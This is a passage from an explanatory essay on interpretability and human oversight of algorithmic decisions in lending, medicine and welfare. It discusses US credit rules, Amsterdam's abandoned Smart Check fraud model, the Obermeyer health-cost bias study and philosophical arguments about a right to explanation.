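In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, confirmed that lenders cannot use a complex model if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. In a 2023 circular, it told lenders not to choose the nearest reason on its sample form if that was not the real reason.

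The circulars interpret a duty that comes from the Act and Regulation B, which in 2026 still required lenders to give reasons, whatever model they used. In November 2025 the bureau proposed changing Regulation B's rules on discrimination, not the duty to give reasons. The change would end liability under the Act for policies that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate, which would make it harder for applicants to use evidence of how a model's results differ across groups.

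### Medical software that a clinician can review

In American law, whether medical software is regulated as a medical device can depend on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. A 2016 statute exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images or certain signals and it lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation. The review requirement is in the statute, so the Food and Drug Administration's revision of its guidance in January 2026 did not change it.

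Software that fails the test is still legal, but the agency can regulate it as a device and may require evidence that it is safe and effective. An opaque program can therefore reach patients if it performs well in testing, while a program whose basis clinicians can review may avoid the agency's scrutiny.

Seeing the calculation may not be enough for such a review, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. The agency's guidance recommends describing the data and validation behind the software as well as its logic.

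### One refused loan under both systems

Suppose a bank uses an additive scoring model and automatically refuses any applicant who scores below 100 points. One applicant scores 70, partly because two missed payments on the record belong to someone else with the same name. The figures are invented.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
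| Missed payments | 10 | 28 | 30 |
| Debt relative to income | 16 | 20 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 14 | 24 | 20 |
| Income | 30 | 29 | 32 |
| Total | 70 | 101 | 110 |

In the United States, the bank has to choose its principal reasons. The commentary on Regulation B allows it to do this in several ways, including by comparing the applicant with either of the averages in the table. Compared with applicants who just passed, this applicant lost the most points on missed payments (18) and credit history (10). Compared with all applicants, the largest losses were on missed payments (20) and debt (12). A bank that gives two reasons could therefore truthfully name either credit history or debt as the second. If the model were a black box, the bank could calculate similar differences with SHAP, using one of these groups as the baseline, but it would have to check that the results were accurate.

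The applicant can discover the error with either notice. Because the bank used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to the name of the agency that supplied it, a free copy on request and an investigation of disputed entries. The applicant can find the two wrong payments and have the agency remove them. But the applicant cannot tell from the notice whether those payments decided the outcome. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives the applicant no right to have a person reconsider the refusal, so they may have to apply again.

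In the EU, the applicant can ask the bank for the personal data it used and an explanation of the result. A counterfactual explanation would work well here. If the applicant had missed no payments, that factor would be worth 42 points and the total would be 70 − 10 + 42 = 102, so the bank would have granted the loan. Clearing all debts would raise the debt factor to 40 points and the total to only 94. The bank can check both statements by running the model, even if the model is a black box. The applicant can then have the data corrected, ask for human intervention and contest the refusal.

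However, a bank can choose an unhelpful counterfactual. If a very long credit history earned 44 points, the total would reach 100. The bank could truthfully say that a much longer history would have changed the result, and the applicant might never think about missed payments. The right to see the underlying data is therefore as important as the explanation.

Both systems work less well when the data are correct but the model is unfair. Suppose the model penalises short credit histories more than the risk justifies, and recent immigrants tend to have short histories. An American notice would correctly list "length of credit history", and a European explanation would correctly state that a longer history would have helped. To show that the penalty is unjustified, the applicant would need repayment records and the model's results for many other people, which neither explanation includes. A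 regulator or auditor with access to the bank's records could find this kind of fault much more easily.

### What overseers need

If the European applicant asks for human intervention, a loan officer has to be able to notice the mistake and do something about it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, describe four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues had proposed:

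- Causal power: the officer can overrule the refusal.
- Epistemic access: the officer knows enough to recognise the problem, for example because the payment records are available.
- Self-control: the officer is not too tired, for example, to make a considered decision.
- Fitting intentions: the officer is motivated to do the job properly.

An explanation of the model helps meet only the second condition, because the officer could fully understand the score and still have no authority to approve the loan.

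Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) develop a broader framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Overseers need relevant information, which they must notice and interpret correctly. They must also be able to intervene, and the intervention must be practical in the circumstances.

The framework divides oversight into layers because one person rarely has all of this. At the bank, a loan officer could correct a single refusal as it happens. A technical team could review thousands of decisions, find that the system often confuses people with the same name, and fix the error. A compliance officer could enforce legal duties, for instance by ordering the team to retrain the model. Unfair treatment of a group may be visible only in the combined results, so the loan officer should not be the only safeguard against it.

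Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This suggests the template can reveal weaknesses in a plan, but the researchers did not test whether it reduces harm.

Overseeing an AI system also has to be bearable for the people who do it. Faas and colleagues held workshops with four groups of three people from computer science and psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted clear responsibilities, insight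 into how the system reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the task and contact with other overseers.

These findings come from small workshops about what overseers want, and they do not show that a better interface would help overseers catch more mistakes. Concentrating on borderline cases can also let errors through. The applicant with 70 points was far below the pass mark, so an officer who reviewed only scores close to 100 would have missed the error.

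The 2026 amendment also affects training. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to support its development but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Act separately requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent and trained people, but that duty has been postponed.

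### Green's criticism and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do more harm than good. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies still make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable, and they shift responsibility from the agencies and companies behind those systems to front-line staff.

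An example in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* shows why the task is so difficult. An AI system diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and the doctors who oversee it would be right in 80% of cases on their own. Suppose also that each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and that the system and the doctors make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases, they would disagree in 26:

- AI right, doctor wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18
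- AI wrong, doctor right: 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8

A doctor who overruled the system at every disagreement would correct eight mistakes and introduce 18. Even a doctor who overruled it in half of the eight cases where it was wrong and a quarter of the 18 where it was right would introduce slightly more mistakes than they corrected, 4.5 on average against four. The doctor has to recognise in which disagreements the system is wrong, and experiments on overreliance suggest that explanations help little with this.

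In-Mind also supports Green's point about legitimacy. There is strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces the risks. Patients may assume that a doctor can explain or change the system's diagnosis when the doctor can do neither. In-Mind calls the AI Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve".

One reply to Green is that people sometimes catch mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. The call workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about each family, which someone who sees only a score and its explanation would lack.

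In-Mind replies that preventing errors is only one possible purpose of oversight. A person who can listen to an applicant and change a decision makes the decision easier to contest, even if they rarely improve the system's average accuracy. For example, an applicant can give the loan officer a fact that the model never had. But this defence requires the officer to have real authority, and an organisation should not present the arrangement as protection against errors in general.

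Green proposes instead that institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the plan. Article 14 partly answers the criticism by requiring effective oversight, but it does not require a trial with the people who will do the overseeing. The bank could run such a trial fairly easily by planting known errors among real applications and counting how many its loan officers correct and how many sound decisions they overturn.

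## Is interpretability necessary or sufficient for ethical oversight?

Interpretability is not sufficient for ethical oversight. Amsterdam built an interpretable welfare model, tested it for bias and corrected it, but still had to abandon it after a live trial. Interpretability is also unnecessary for some of the most important oversight tasks. In the United States, researchers found racial bias in a health-care algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' health, without examining its inner workings. Other tasks are hard to do without reasons for individual decisions.

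### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A caseworker in Amsterdam reviews every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

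Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided inputs that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postal codes. They also carried out privacy and human rights assessments and hired the consulting firm Deloitte.

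The city's Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the designers to drop some inputs but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it called for the experiment to end. It considered the experiment disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an independent analysis of the model. Its figures for the first version show why "fair" needs a definition:

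| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

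No adjustment could have equalised everything. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigation. If p is that share, then

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [w / (1 − w)] × d

where the false positive rate is the third measure in the table, w is the share of flags that are wrong, and d is the share of real cases that the model detects. Suppose that w and d were the same for both groups. The false positive rate would still be about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, because p / (1 − p) is 0.89 for one group and 1.48 for the other. Even these shares are uncertain, since they depend on city employees' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

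To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not needed investigation. Before the change, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged the two groups at almost equal rates. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

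### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had shown the same pattern before the project began.

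A poorly chosen threshold probably explains the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all applicants. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of new applications need investigation, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27 in the training data, but among new applicants the odds are

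1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

or a chance of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold would have fixed this easily, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Part of that reversal could be due to chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap of 2.2 percentage points would have had a standard error of about 1.6. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing but could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

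Interpretability helped outsiders examine the model. It had only 15 meaningful inputs, so welfare recipients could object to particular ones, and journalists could invent an applicant and follow the score. But the city discovered both the original bias and its reversal by counting wrongful flags in each group. The model's curves showed how the number of addresses changed the score, but detecting the bias also required knowing how that number differed between groups and how often the resulting flags were wrong.

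Openness about a system can also leave the public with outdated information. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But the entry still includes claims that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff. The pilot did not support these claims.

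### When a simpler rule is less fair

The designers of Smart Check hoped that a readable model would make unfairness easier to find. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplification can itself create unfairness. They consider an institution that has to rank applicants from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D. Each applicant has a set of inputs x and a true value f(x), such as the chance of completing a degree. Two applicants with the same inputs have the same value whichever group they belong to, but members of D less often have the inputs that lead to high values. Formally, if f(x) > f(x′), then

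μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

where μ is the share of the population with those inputs in that group.

A simple rule groups people who share certain inputs, ignores their other inputs, and gives everyone in a group the same score, which is the group's average value. Short decision trees work this way, as do tables that omit some inputs. The institution wants the people it admits to have a high average value (efficiency) and many of them to come from group D (equity).

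Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that is at least as efficient and equitable no matter how many people the institution admits, and both more efficient and more equitable for at least one number of admissions. They also prove that adding group membership to a simple rule that ignores it makes the rule more efficient but less equitable.

The following invented example adapts one of theirs. A college has 1,000 applicants, half from each group.

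| Passed the test? | Strong essay? | Chance of success | Applicants from A | Applicants from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 280 | 30 |
| Yes | No | 50% | 120 | 70 |
| No | Yes | 40% | 70 | 120 |
| No | No | 10% | 30 | 280 |

The college has 200 places and draws lots among applicants with equal scores. If it uses only the test, it draws from the 500 people who passed. Their average chance of success is (310 × 90% + 190 × 50%) / 500 = 74.8%, and 100 of them come from D.

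| Rule | Average chance of success | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 74.8% | 20% |
| Test only, but first admit the 30 from D who also wrote strong essays | 76.3% | 28% |
| Test and group membership | 78.0% | 0% |
| Test and essay | 90.0% | 10% |

The second rule is better on both aims than the first, which used only the test and so gave 30 excellent applicants from D no way to stand out. The third rule shows the danger of leaving out the essay. Among people who passed the test, those from A more often wrote a strong essay, so a college that cannot see essays can raise its success rate by favouring A. A college that sees both the test and the essay gains nothing by knowing an applicant's group.

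Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to an experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks increased under these laws, possibly because employers who could not see a record guessed whether applicants had one based on race.

The theorem does not mean that the most complex rule is the fairest. With 200 places, using both inputs admits a smaller share of D than using the test alone, even if applicants from D win every tie (15%). The improved rule in the example also treats applicants differently by group, which the law may forbid. The theorem also assumes that the institution knows f exactly, so it leaves out the estimation error that can make a complex model worse when data are limited.

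The definition of simplicity is also narrower than interpretability. An additive model such as Smart Check doesn't give everyone in a cell their average value, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. The theorem does apply to a decision tree that a designer has shortened to make it readable. An institution considering such a tree should check whom the omitted inputs would have helped.

### Finding racial bias by comparing outcomes

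American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

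The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at a given score. To estimate how this difference affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

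The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it accurately predicted what it was trained to predict, which was how much a patient would cost the following year. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who checked only the predicted costs would have found almost no racial bias. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and the algorithm treated this lower spending as lower need. To explain the gap in spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and mistrust of the health system, as well as possible discrimination by doctors.

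To test this explanation, the researchers trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different target. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
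| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

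Finding the cause required more access than most outside auditors get. The researchers knew the algorithm's inputs and target and could link each score to later costs and health. They write that without such information, outsiders can only guess why a disparity arises. But they did not need to know how the algorithm combined its inputs. An additive model trained on cost would have had the same problem, and its curves would have accurately shown how it predicted cost. Someone reading those curves might have become suspicious on seeing how much past spending mattered, but the simplest way to find the fault was to check what the score predicted.

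Human review did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

The case also limits the argument for complex models. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that leaving out inputs can improve both accuracy and equity when a model's target is a poor substitute for what an institution cares about. For example, a court may want to predict crime but have records only of arrests. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences. Yet a model trained on arrests will give that person a higher score, because the police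 there will make more arrests in future. The researchers generally advise dropping an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is related in one direction to the recorded outcome and in the opposite direction to the outcome the institution cares about.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on artificial patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Both of their models predicted cost, but one left out past spending and demographic information. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients with serious needs and more Black patients. This result is consistent with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, which assumes that the institution knows the true value it wants to maximise. It also doesn't support interpretability as such, since the smaller model still had 128 inputs.

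### Whether people are owed an explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether results like these are enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London compares opaque models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding its mechanism. They rely on evidence that the treatment works, and London thinks they should be able to rely on an opaque model after careful testing for a specific use.

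This standard requires more than a good score on old records. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the drug, and the equivalent for a model is to measure what happens when doctors act on its predictions.

Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as a justified decision or protection from discrimination. Interpretability is one possible way to get it, and often not the best. The American health-care study supports this view, because patients needed the model to predict a better target. Krishnan's argument is weaker when an explanation is part of what a person wants, as it may be for someone who asks why they lost their income.

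Another objection is that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues point out that human reasoning is also opaque. Judges and officials can give reasons, but these may be rationalisations, and nobody expects them to explain what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues argue that demanding such detail from a machine is a double standard, and that it should be enough for both people and machines to give ordinary reasons.

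Amsterdam's experience partly supports this. The city measured its caseworkers' bias only to have a comparison for the model, and when it stopped the pilot, it went back to those caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked the Pulitzer Center's reporters, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" One answer is that a single model can repeat the same mistake in every application in a city. But a consistent mistake is easier to measure and correct. A city could also respond to the double standard by examining its caseworkers more closely.

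In "The Right to Explanation" (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues for such a right on the grounds that people need explanations to look after their own interests. Explanations help them plan around the rules and challenge officials who break or misapply them. This matters most when people cannot easily avoid an institution. A welfare applicant, for example, depends on the city and needs to know what criteria it uses, why it uses them and how it applied them. Being told that the city's error rates are equal across groups is of little use to the applicant.

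Much of this concerns the institution's rules, so it does not always require an interpretable model. A hospital could have told patients that it ranked them by expected cost even if nobody understood how the model calculated that cost, and many would have seen why that was wrong. Vredenburgh's argument gives a stronger reason for interpretability when the model itself sets the criteria. Smart Check, for example, learned which combinations of assets, addresses and earlier benefits made an application suspicious.

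Some critics object to governments predicting citizens' behaviour at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asks whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Even a perfect explanation of every score would not answer that question.

### What outcome audits can and cannot do

Outcome audits are the best available tool for finding unequal treatment of large groups, comparing a model with the people it replaces, and checking whether a correction worked. They require reliable outcome data, which an institution may not have for everyone. If investigators check only the applicants a model flags, an auditor can count how many were flagged wrongly but not how many real cases the model missed.

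Auditors also need access. Amsterdam could not legally give individual records to Lighthouse Reports, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code for a similar system in Rotterdam so it could examine the model from the inside.

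Rare failures are harder to detect. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 10,000, an audit of 1,600 cases has a 15% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.9999¹⁶⁰⁰). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 cases. Small groups cause a similar problem. De Zwart warned that a model could treat men and women equally, and migrants and non-migrants equally, but still discriminate against migrant women. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, so 1,600 applications would leave an average of 50 in each.

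A readable model can help an expert notice an implausible pattern that affects very few people, such as the drop in predicted risk for pneumonia patients over 100. Testing a black box on invented cases can reveal some of the same faults. Neither method reliably catches a dangerous combination of inputs that nobody thinks to examine.

An audit's findings also reflect the conditions under which the data were collected. A readable model can help experts foresee what will go wrong when those conditions change, as the asthma rule did in the pneumonia project. But it does not guarantee that they will foresee it, and nobody predicted from Smart Check's curves that its bias would reverse. An institution therefore needs to repeat the audit when it changes its practice or applies a model to different people, whether or not it can read the model.

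The need for reasons is clearest when someone appeals a decision. If an audit finds that a model is right about 95% of the people it flags, that does not help an applicant show that they are among the other 5%. They need to know which facts counted against them so that they can dispute a wrong address or explain an unusual payment. Even with a black-box model, the institution can find out whether a disputed fact mattered by changing it and running the model again.

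An official can also decide the case without relying on the score. According to the Algorithm Register, this was the plan in Amsterdam, where one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. If the city refused benefits, it could base the refusal on evidence such as bank records, and the applicant could contest that evidence without knowing anything about the model. But an applicant who objected to the investigation itself, with its home visit and delayed payments, would need to know why the model had flagged them.
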